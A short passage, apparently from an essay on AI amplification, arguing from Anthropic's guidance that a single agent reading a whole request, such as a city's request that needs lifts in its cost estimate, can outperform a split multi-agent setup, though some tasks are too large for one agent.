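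Sometimes the best precaution is not to split the task. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns that developers often use several agents where one would do better. A single agent that reads the city's whole request is more likely to include the lifts in its cost estimate. Developers don't have that option when a task is too big for one agent, as many of the tasks amplification is meant for would be.
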